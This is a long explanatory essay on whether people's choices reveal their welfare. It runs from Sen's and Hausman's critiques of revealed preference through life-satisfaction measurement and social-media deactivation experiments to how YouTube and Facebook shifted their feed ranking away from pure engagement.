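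*Rational Fools* contrasts two ways people depart from self-interest. A woman who helps a stranger because his distress upsets her acts from sympathy. Helping relieves her own distress too, so her choice can still be what is best for her. If his distress doesn't affect her but she helps because she thinks it wrong to leave him, even though helping makes her worse off, she acts from commitment. Sen proposed replacing the single preference ranking with a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings. This structure could represent a smoker who prefers to smoke but would also prefer to be someone who didn't.

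Defenders of revealed preference have replied that their theory describes patterns of choice, whatever produces them, and never denied that people have motives. Hédoin, who examines this modern version of the theory, finds that it partly escapes Sen's critique. The reply works well for a theory that predicts demand, but it doesn't justify judging welfare by choice. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, someone still has to show that satisfying it is good for the chooser.

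*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses another of Sen's examples, which challenges the requirement that choices be consistent. A polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. He has chosen nothing over an apple, and then an apple over nothing, so his choices are inconsistent even though they make sense. An economist can make them consistent by treating "the last apple" as a different good from "an apple". But if she keeps adding such details to the descriptions of goods, no two choices will be comparable, and the consistency requirement will rule out nothing.

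Habit causes the opposite problem. Someone who buys the same cigarettes every week with little thought may be perfectly consistent. An observer can conclude from the test that her behaviour is regular, but she might still regret every packet.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman draws a more moderate conclusion, using the example of Jill, who drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. In one sense she prefers wine and gives it up to keep her promise, but she prefers water when everything that matters to her is taken into account. Fanciullo explains the difference by separating what attracts a person from what she is merely disposed to do, such as going to a dentist she dreads. Her choices reveal what she is disposed to do, while her welfare is tied more closely to what attracts her.

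Hausman argues that a person's preferences can be good evidence of what would make her better off, provided that she is pursuing her own benefit and is well informed about it, but that satisfying them is not itself what makes her better off. Self-interest is probably the easier condition to meet in AI products. People mostly watch videos for themselves, and rarely because of a promise or duty. A viewer who stays up until 2 a.m. may know how tired she will be but lack the self-control to stop. Lack of information is a bigger problem when someone asks a chatbot about a medicine or a contract, because she is asking about something she doesn't know.

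### When choices mislead

Economists have also tried to identify in advance which choices may not reflect people's interests. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five signs that the two may differ: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing, and choices that spread costs and benefits over time. Most of their evidence comes from retirement savings.

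Four companies changed what happened to new employees who did nothing about the savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were. An economist who inferred preferences from these records would conclude that most employees didn't want the plan under the old rule and nearly all wanted it under the new one. Unless the new recruits happened to have very different tastes, at least one of these conclusions is wrong. We can't tell which from the figures alone, though at three of the four companies, employees who stayed out missed money that the company would have added to their contributions.

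As evidence on complexity, Beshears and colleagues cite a finding that participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on a plan's menu. That is only a correlation, but in an intervention at two firms, offering employees one ready-made option while keeping all the others raised enrolment by 10 to 22 percentage points.

Their case about company shares is stronger in one respect, because it involves a factual mistake. In surveys, workers on average rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. If a worker puts all her savings into those shares because she thinks they are safer, her choice doesn't show that she likes risk. Experience doesn't quickly correct the error either, since people save for retirement only once. After Enron and two other large companies went bankrupt and wiped out their employees' holdings, workers elsewhere did little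 to reduce their own holdings of their employers' shares.

Choices over time can conflict even when a person is fully informed. Beshears and colleagues use a model in which a person counts everything after the present moment at a fraction, β, of its full value. Take β = ½, and suppose that going to bed on time costs our viewer 4 units of fun tonight and brings her 6 units of benefit tomorrow. At breakfast both lie in the future:

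−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

so she plans an early night. At 11 p.m. the fun is immediate:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

so she keeps watching. The app records her viewing at 11 p.m. and usually has no record of what she planned at breakfast.

Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to estimate people's real interests, none of which they consider ideal. They don't conclude that economists should discard behaviour, and the six include looking at decisions people have to make actively, as well as asking people what they prefer. Another, fitting a model of both preferences and mistakes, requires the researcher to state which of a person's tendencies count as mistakes. For instance, she might treat people's attitudes to risk as real preferences and their impatience as a mistake. She can estimate from the data how impatient people are, but she has to judge for herself whether that impatience should count.

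### Repairing choice, and whether anything lies beneath it

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do without the idea of real interests. They describe each decision by the options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation such as the time or which option is the default. This feature may affect the choice, but a planner would not treat it as part of the outcome. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

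Suppose our viewer can go to bed at 11 p.m., 1 a.m. or 3 a.m. Asked in the morning, she always picks the earliest bedtime on offer. Asked late at night, she picks 1 a.m. if it is available, and otherwise picks 11 p.m. over 3 a.m. She never picks 3 a.m. when she has another option, so it ranks below both of the others. But her choice between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. depends on when someone asks, so the rule leaves those two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other rule can rank more options without overruling some choice.

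However, the rule leaves many of the most important cases unresolved. Some of the employees in the savings study would presumably have stayed out under one default and in under the other, so the rule can't determine whether joining was better for them. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to discard some choices before applying it, such as those made when someone was confused or manipulated. Without the viewer's late-night choices, 11 p.m. ranks first.

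Bernheim and Rangel accept that patterns of choice alone can't settle whether to discard the morning choices or the late-night ones. Some would say that the morning choice is the better guide because temptation doesn't affect it. Others would say that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and that plans made in advance are too intellectual. An analyst who discards the late-night choices is therefore relying on a view about welfare that didn't come from the choices themselves.

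The British economist Robert Sugden goes further and doubts that there is a true preference to recover. In 2016, he and two co-authors argued that behavioural economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and think they can find out what the agent wants by removing the shell's errors. But a man who takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake first, and fruit when it puts fruit first, may have reasoned well and known all the facts both times. If so, correcting for mistakes would not change his choices, and he may have no "real" preference between the two. Sugden would rather judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want.

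Sugden's reply counts more against Beshears and colleagues, who look for a person's actual interests, than against Bernheim and Rangel, who make no claim about what lies behind a choice. But even against Beshears and colleagues, it is less convincing when someone has a fact wrong. Anyone can see that the worker who thinks her employer's shares are safe is mistaken, without imagining a second, rational worker inside her. The reply is more convincing where the facts are clear and only the setting changes, as with the cake. The late-night viewer falls in between, since she makes no factual error but wishes the next day that she had stopped.

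Most participants in this dispute now accept that people's choices are some evidence of what is good for them, but not always reliable evidence. They disagree about who may disregard a choice, and for what reasons. A choice might be disregarded because the person regretted it or was tired when making it, but this means treating people's reports of how they feel as evidence. Economists have increasingly done so since happiness surveys became common, despite the surveys' faults.

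## Can welfare be measured directly, and does it disagree with choice?

In the 1970s, economists returned to using people's reports of their own feelings, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*. Researchers can compare people's choices with these reports, rather than only with other choices. If someone gets what she chose and reports being worse off, either the choice or the report is misleading, and deciding which depends partly on how good the surveys are.

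### What the surveys record

Since April 2011 the UK's Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of adults four questions, which HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reproduces. The best known is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The others are about how worthwhile people find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely").

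Life satisfaction works well for valuing lasting changes such as losing a job, but poorly for brief experiences such as a trip to the cinema. For those, researchers measure momentary mood, either by prompting people at random times to report how they feel or by asking them how they felt during each episode of the previous day.

The World Health Organization's WHO-5 scale falls between the two. People rate how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and found daily life interesting. Each of the five ratings runs from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and the total is multiplied by four to give a score out of 100. Someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 1 and 3 scores 48. Clinicians commonly treat 50 or below as a reason to check for depression.

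Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, tested how repeatable answers to well-being questions are by questioning 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two answers was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for mood, which was calculated from a diary of the previous day. Answers this noisy aren't much use for judging one person's well-being, but they are good enough for averages over thousands of people.

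Bias is a bigger problem for such averages. Angus Deaton (2012), in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, found that people asked about politics just before rating their lives gave much lower ratings. The drop was larger than any the financial crisis caused in the same measure. A company that moved its well-being question within a survey could easily mistake the resulting change for an effect of its product.

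The evidence on validity is more encouraging. HM Treasury cites findings that unemployed people report lower well-being for as long as they are out of work, and that people don't get used to noise or unpleasant working conditions. People do adapt to many other changes, including some pay rises and promotions. The benefit may have worn off, or people may now judge their lives by a higher standard, and survey answers alone don't show which. Sen's worry about people who lower their expectations therefore applies to surveys as well as to choices.

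### What one point of life satisfaction is worth

In 2009 a commission set up by the French president and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to put less emphasis on measuring production and more on measuring well-being. It wanted statistical offices to ask people how they rate their lives.

In 2021 the UK Treasury valued a one-point increase in one person's life satisfaction for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Officials call this increase a WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year.

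HM Treasury illustrates the method with a trial that raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, which is worth 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year for each participant. Suppose a council could do the same for 1,000 lonely residents by running social clubs, at a cost of £4.5 million. Leaving out discounting, the appraisal looks like this:

| Assumption | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
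| Central price, effect lasts two years | £5.2 million | +£0.7 million |
| Low price, effect lasts two years | £4.0 million | −£0.5 million |
| High price, effect lasts two years | £6.4 million | +£1.9 million |
| Central price, effect halves in the second year | £3.9 million | −£0.6 million |

The clubs pass at the central price but fail at the low one. They also fail if residents adapt and lose half the benefit after a year, so the council would need to follow people long enough to see whether this happens.

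HM Treasury derived the low end of its price range for life satisfaction from the value that the government already placed on a year of good health, and the high end from estimates of how much income raises life satisfaction. Health officials estimate the value of a healthy year by surveying people about what they would pay, so that value is a stated preference. Converting even an official measure of welfare into pounds therefore relies partly on preferences.

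The guidance includes a case where the two approaches can be compared. Anglian Water, a water company, commissioned a study that matched flood records to the life satisfaction of people living nearby. Its customers had also stated how much they would pay to reduce flood risk.

| Type of flood | Value per property from life satisfaction | Value per property from stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
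| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

Life satisfaction and stated preferences rank the floods in the same order, but life satisfaction gives values 28% to 127% higher. HM Treasury says this is because the life satisfaction answers came from people who had been flooded, while the stated preferences were about a hypothetical risk. Other differences between households might also explain part of the apparent effect of flooding, according to the study.

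The UK government still treats life satisfaction as one method among several. Under *The Green Book (2026)*, its current guide to appraising public spending, officials should start with market prices and use other methods where prices are missing or misleading. They may use stated preference only when they have no robust data on revealed preference. They may also use the WELLBY, a measure based on life satisfaction, on the grounds that it reflects what people have experienced rather than what they predict.

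International practice is further behind. In May 2026 a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed 31 indicators to accompany gross domestic product (GDP), including life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), acknowledges that many countries don't run the necessary surveys regularly, and that figures for several indicators arrive two to four years late. The experts could not agree on a single headline number to set against GDP.

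Governments haven't settled that question either. In September 2026, the United Nations (2026) reported that some contributors to its consultation wanted one composite index, others wanted a few headline measures, and others wanted none. In November, Spain and Malaysia, which are leading the talks, published a plan that should end in negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

The experts' explanation for why GDP has lasted resembles the argument about clicks. They attribute part of its influence to its release every quarter as one simple number. But they give other reasons, including GDP's place in legislation and finance, and politicians' weak incentives to change. Ease of measurement also shaped the indicators they proposed, because they made the availability of data a central consideration in choosing them.

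### Can a scale show who is happier?

HM Treasury treats every step on the scale as worth the same to everybody, so moving one person from 3 to 4 counts as much as moving another from 7 to 8. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) challenge a broader version of this assumption. They argue that answers given in ordered categories almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average.

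Take two towns of 100 people each, with invented answers.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 10 | 70 | 20 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Barton | 20 | 55 | 25 | 2.05 | 2.55 |

Ashby is happier if the three answers are equally spaced, but Barton is happier if being very happy is far better than being pretty happy. Both ways of scoring keep the answers in the right order, and nothing in the survey favours one over the other.

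Each answer also covers a range of feelings. Suppose a third town, Colby, has 10 people who are not too happy, 60 who are pretty happy and 30 who are very happy. Colby seems happier than Ashby however the answers are scored. But Ashby could still have the higher average happiness if its 20 very happy people are ecstatic and Colby's 30 are barely happy enough to choose that answer. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that there could be "differences in intensity within the categories" that such studies can't measure.

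Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and estimating the curve's mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ. But the answers fit equally well if the bell curve describes the logarithm of happiness. In that case, average happiness is

e^(μ + σ²/2)

and a group with a lower μ can come out ahead if its members differ more from one another. With μ = 1.0 and σ = 1.0, the average is about 4.5. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1.2, it is about 5.1, so the ranking reverses. If the group with the higher μ also has the larger σ, stretching the bottom of the scale instead of the top can reverse the ranking. Only when the two standard deviations are exactly equal does this kind of reversal fail.

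Bond and Lang applied the argument to nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them, using transformations they considered plausible. The results included the Easterlin paradox, the finding that countries don't become happier as they grow richer. Bond and Lang also looked at Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. They report that whether it made the families happier depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution. They obtain their main result even when they assume, generously, that everybody uses the scale in the same way.

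One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. Stretching a scale can't change who is in the middle, as Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*. Medians work less well when a survey offers only three answers. The middle person in each of Ashby, Barton and Colby is "pretty happy", so telling the towns apart requires a finer scale or a further assumption.

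Other studies have looked for evidence of how answers on the scale correspond to feelings. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, timed people's answers, reasoning that someone close to the line between two categories takes longer to decide. Their data contradicted the usual assumptions in some cases but were broadly consistent with the conclusions researchers had drawn from those assumptions. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, used about 700,000 observations of people followed over time in three countries. The lower people rated their feelings about a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line, which would be unlikely if the steps on the scale were very uneven.

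People use rating scales differently, though. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online participants calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone. The ratings varied a lot, in ways related to age and other characteristics. Correcting for this changed some standard findings about who is happier. A randomised experiment is less exposed to the problem because each group should contain the same mix of people who rate high and people who rate low, but its result is still biased if the treatment changes how people use the scale.

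Bond and Lang's objection is logically sound, and it should reduce confidence in small differences between groups with different spreads. But it isn't a reason to prefer data on choices, which also give only an ordering and don't allow any comparison between people. Converting choices into money creates a scale, but its steps are uneven in a known direction because a pound matters more to a poor person. The formula in the UK government's guide weights a pound that goes to a household on half the median income about 2.5 times as heavily as one that goes to a household on the median.

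### Would people choose what they expect to make them happier?

The most direct way to compare choice with welfare is to ask the same person about both. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) described hypothetical decisions to about 2,700 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, students at Cornell University and a national telephone sample. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and six hours of sleep. People reported which option they would choose and which they thought would give them higher well-being.

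The two answers matched 83% of the time. The figure ranged from well under 50% to more than 95%, depending on the decision, the sample and the measure of well-being. The mismatches were also systematic. When people would choose the option they expected to make them less happy, it was often because they expected it to give them more purpose, control over their lives or social status, or to make their families happier.

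Little is at stake in a hypothetical choice, so the same four economists next studied a real one. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of residencies, the hospital posts where new doctors train. A central system uses the rankings to assign the posts, so the students had strong reasons to rank carefully. The students also predicted how happy and how satisfied with life they would be in each post, and rated its features.

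The students' choices and their expected well-being implied substantially different trade-offs between those features. Prestige, for example, counted for more in their choices than in their expected well-being. Expected life satisfaction matched the choices more closely than expected happiness did, even when the economists added up happiness over the students' future careers. So whether a researcher finds that choice and well-being disagree depends partly on which kind of well-being she measures.

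Neither study shows that people choose badly. A student who picks a prestigious hospital over a pleasant one may care about things that a happiness question leaves out. Both studies also rely on people's predictions of their own happiness, so a student who predicts wrongly could choose the option she expects to make her happiest and regret it.

In another 2014 paper, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot tried to build a measure of well-being out of preferences. About 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical improvements, drawn from a list of more than a hundred aspects of a good life. Their choices gave high weight to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to family, health, security and freedom. To measure one person's welfare this way, a researcher needs that person's weights for all these aspects and her current level of each. Recording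 someone's preferences thoroughly is about as hard as recording her welfare, and clicks are easy to collect because they record so little of what she prefers.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

To find out whether people are right about what benefits them, researchers have to change what those people do and then ask how they feel. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, did this before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Roughly 60% would accept less than $102, and the economists paid a randomly chosen group of them $102 to deactivate.

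Leaving freed up about an hour a day, and people spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. At the end, they knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who had stayed on an index of well-being that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety.

The two measures can be put on one scale with HM Treasury's price, given some strong assumptions. Suppose that life satisfaction rose by the same 0.09 SD for the whole four weeks, and that one SD is about two points out of ten. The gain from leaving would be

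0.09 × 2 × (4/52) × £13,000 ≈ £180

Everyone in the experiment had asked for less than $102, or roughly £80, as compensation for giving up Facebook. Leaving was therefore a cost of up to £80 when measured by choice, but a benefit of about £180 when measured by well-being. The exact figures mean little, but which measure shows a cost and which shows a benefit doesn't depend on HM Treasury's price.

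The result has several possible explanations. People may value the news and contact that Facebook provides for reasons other than happiness. Those who left also knew they were in an experiment about Facebook and may have reported what they thought the researchers expected. But some of them seem to have changed their minds about Facebook. Several weeks after the experiment, those who had left were using the Facebook app about 22% less than those who had stayed, and they asked for less money to leave again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures based on willingness to pay may overstate what users gain.

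A larger experiment before the 2020 election found a similar but smaller effect. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott et al. compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD for Facebook and 0.04 SD for Instagram.

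Habit and weak self-control could explain why people keep using something that makes them slightly less happy. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for both with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid one group to spend less time on social media, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day (39%). In the three weeks after the payments stopped, use was still 19 minutes a day lower, which suggests that these apps are habit-forming. Another group received no payment, only a tool for limiting their own future use, and cut their use by 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks.

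Someone with perfect self-control would have no use for such a tool. From these results and a model of how habits form, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model's assumption that people judge better when they set a limit than when they are using the apps. By the same estimate, more than two-thirds of use has other causes.

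Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found a different trap, which can affect even people with excellent self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they were willing to pay $28 and $10, respectively, to have the other students' accounts deactivated along with their own.

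So the average user would pay to have everyone leave the app, including her, but would have to be paid to leave on her own. Both answers are sensible, because someone who leaves alone misses what everyone else is talking about. The answers are preferences about two different options, not reports of happiness. The app records only whether each student opens it, and gives students no way to choose that everyone leaves.

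### How often choice and well-being part ways

In the 2012 study, choices and expected well-being matched in 83% of the answers, so a recorded choice is usually decent evidence of what the chooser expects to be good for her. Choices also agree with how satisfied people are, not only with what they expect. Dissatisfied people do leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and the floods that people would pay most to avoid were also the ones that lowered their life satisfaction most.

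When measured welfare and choice disagree, the difference tends to be small for the average person. On the assumptions used above, leaving Facebook raised life satisfaction by about 0.18 points out of ten, roughly a third of the 0.51-point loss from having sewage in the home. But small effects add up across hundreds of millions of people, and some users could benefit a lot from leaving while others are worse off. Economists also picked social media partly because they suspected it did harm, so these studies don't show how common such conflicts are across all the things people choose.

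The conflicts found between choice and well-being occur when people choose out of habit, go against their own earlier plans, value something other than their own happiness, or use a product because everyone else does. Choosing a job involves some of these conditions, but people usually decide slowly and can compare the job with ones they have had. Opening a feed late at night can involve all of them within a few seconds, so the 83% agreement probably overstates how well a click tracks well-being.

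## Why do recommender systems rank by engagement?

A click is weak evidence that a video did the viewer any good, and the companies that run large feeds have long known that clicks can mislead. YouTube moved away from relying on clicks in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook began asking users whether posts were worth their time. Most large platforms still rank mainly by predicted engagement because, according to people who have worked on these systems, it brings users back. Their evidence also shows that companies can rarely tell whether a new ranking made users better off.

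### What the formula adds up

Facebook's ranking formula, like X's, gives each predicted action a weight. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) describes leaked documents that list the weights for early 2018. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment (about five words or more) 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

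Suppose two close friends of a user have each posted something, and Facebook's models estimate these invented probabilities:

| Action | Points | Holiday photo | Rant about parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% (0.20 points) | 5% (0.05 points) |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 4% (0.20 points) | 4% (0.20 points) |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% (0.15 points) | 2% (0.60 points) |
| Total | | 0.55 | 0.85 |

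The rant ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the rant came from someone who only shared a group with the user, its score would halve to about 0.43 and the photo would rank first.

Engineers can also add a predicted survey answer to the score. If they gave a weight of one to the chance that the user would call a post worth her time, and that chance was 60% for the photo and 20% for the rant, the photo would win by 1.15 to 1.05. The arithmetic doesn't favour engagement, so the choice to rank by it must come from elsewhere in the company.

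*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which a platform can have an objective.

| Level | What it settles | Typical measure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether the business is doing well | Daily active users, revenue | Ongoing |
| Team goal | Whether a team's work paid off | Difference in use from a "holdout" group that never got the new features | 6 to 12 months |
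| Launch decision | Whether to release one change | Difference in clicks, views or quality in an A/B test | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking weight | Which post goes first | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Each time the feed loads |

A platform can rank by engagement without valuing engagement for its own sake. According to Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for more retention. Most listed platforms publish only one non-financial figure each quarter, the number of active users. Individual teams still often get short-term engagement targets, which Cunningham attributes mainly to engagement being easier to measure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says companies also often tie employees' performance measures and incentives to engagement.

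This is a limited form of measurability bias. An easily recorded measure of use serves as a proxy for one that takes longer to record, and neither is meant to measure welfare.

### YouTube moves from clicks to stars

At first, YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone much the same "Trending" page, which few people watched. It later personalised its recommendations but still relied heavily on clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likened this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it, and announced that watch time would count for more.

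Later that year, YouTube gave creators two reasons: longer viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they found, and it created more opportunities to earn revenue. The target was the length of the whole visit, so a video also got credit for what people watched after it.

When YouTube switched its recommender from clicks to watch time, views immediately fell by 20%, according to the company's own 2021 history of the system, written by Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building it. YouTube kept the change even though it had been maximising views, and it reported that retention rose in the long run, as Cunningham and colleagues note. But this improvement took little extra effort, because watch time is about as easy to log as a click.

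Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or a recipe, and cites such regret as a reason to measure more than watch time. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never see or answer the question, so engineers train a model to predict everyone's ratings and test it on real ratings held out of the training data.

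A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the site's recommendations had focused on satisfaction since 2016, using surveys along with shares, likes and dislikes. Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025) reports that a senior YouTube director still described the system as weighing satisfaction alongside watch time.

Star ratings correct for misleading thumbnails and for videos that people leave running. They help less when someone enjoys every video but regrets staying up until 2 a.m., because she rates each video separately.

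### Facebook tries to measure meaning

In late 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. In just over a month, staff built a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the source of the weights in the example. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post as a result.

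The weights therefore mixed what people said they valued with what kept them posting, and an angry comment could earn as many points as a kind one. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the research looked limited because the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts and comments.

During 2018, MSI increased social interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. European political parties also complained about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had taken the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative, though the party had an interest in blaming Facebook for its own conduct.

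Facebook adjusted the weights repeatedly. It cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in 2020, to zero. Before the cut to zero, the staff involved asked communications colleagues whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Facebook's ranking team had already concluded in early 2019 that MSI no longer increased how often people opened the app.

Facebook also began to ask users about posts directly. In May 2019 it started using surveys to find links worth people's time, and in August it extended them to photos and videos, according to its *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019). In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021), a product director at the company, argued that survey answers give a fuller picture than engagement because people mostly give them outside the moment of reacting to a post. Gupta also announced tests of other questions,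 including whether a post was inspirational. Facebook had more than two billion users, who were filling in "tens of thousands" of feed surveys a day, according to Social Media Today.

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook asked users in 2020 whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad for the world" about posts that reached many people, so engineers trained a model to predict that answer and moved such posts down the feed. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable material in the feed than the first, but it didn't reduce use, and it was approved. A Facebook spokesman said the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect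 on time spent.

Facebook had the survey answers and a model that could apply them to every post, but still chose the weaker version after seeing the effect on use, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the decision. The case is less clear evidence about users' own welfare, since a post can be bad for the world and pleasant to read. According to former employees whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook also chose the survey's wording because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

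### What the platforms learned about retention

The best public summary of such evidence is the 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which grew out of a one-day workshop. The workshop's 18 participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. They discussed 20 draft propositions and looked for consensus. The organisers then added public evidence for each proposition, much of it from documents that Frances Haugen had leaked from Facebook. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, co-author Jonathan Stray described the paper as a record of conventional wisdom that nobody had publicly documented at this level.

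That origin limits what the paper can prove. Outsiders can't check a claim attributed to "one platform", and much of the rest depends on whatever one whistleblower copied from one company. Its authors also believe that platforms should rely more on signals other than engagement, although several of their findings are hard to reconcile with that view.

The participants agreed that engagement ranking keeps people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking usually raises daily active users by 1% to 9% in the long term. None of these experiments isolates the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ranked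 feeds also used other signals and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters.

In a 2018 slideshow titled "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee answered "Probably". According to *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin), the employee thought the evidence for ranking was nearly universal, but argued that ranking had changed what a friend request means. If the feed hides people whose posts don't interest a user, she loses nothing by accepting every request, and people share less that is personal.

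Some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. Participants said that high-effort actions, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, tend to be worth more than a like. Later industry studies support this. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest, where people save images to return to, increased its number of active users by 0.1% by training its ranking to favour images that users would come back to. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saves and deep exploration were the strongest predictors of long-term retention, and that heavy but shallow browsing was often a misleading signal.

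Ranking by engagement also tends to favour low-quality posts, such as clickbait. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they don't like those posts. Platforms therefore add terms for quality to their ranking formulas, based on paid raters, rules of thumb or classifiers. In two cases, a short test would have misled a company about these terms.

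Facebook removed many of its quality terms for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. At YouTube, demoting "trashy" or tabloid-style videos cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months watch time had passed that of the holdout group. YouTube reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months. In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against the quality terms.

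Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who also co-wrote the paper, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit two years away. Cunningham says platforms have been slow to improve quality partly because predicting engagement is a well-defined problem with a record of success, while quality is hard to define and validate. Cunningham adds that some engineers believe engagement reveals what users prefer and that judging quality is paternalistic, and that companies fear looking politically biased.

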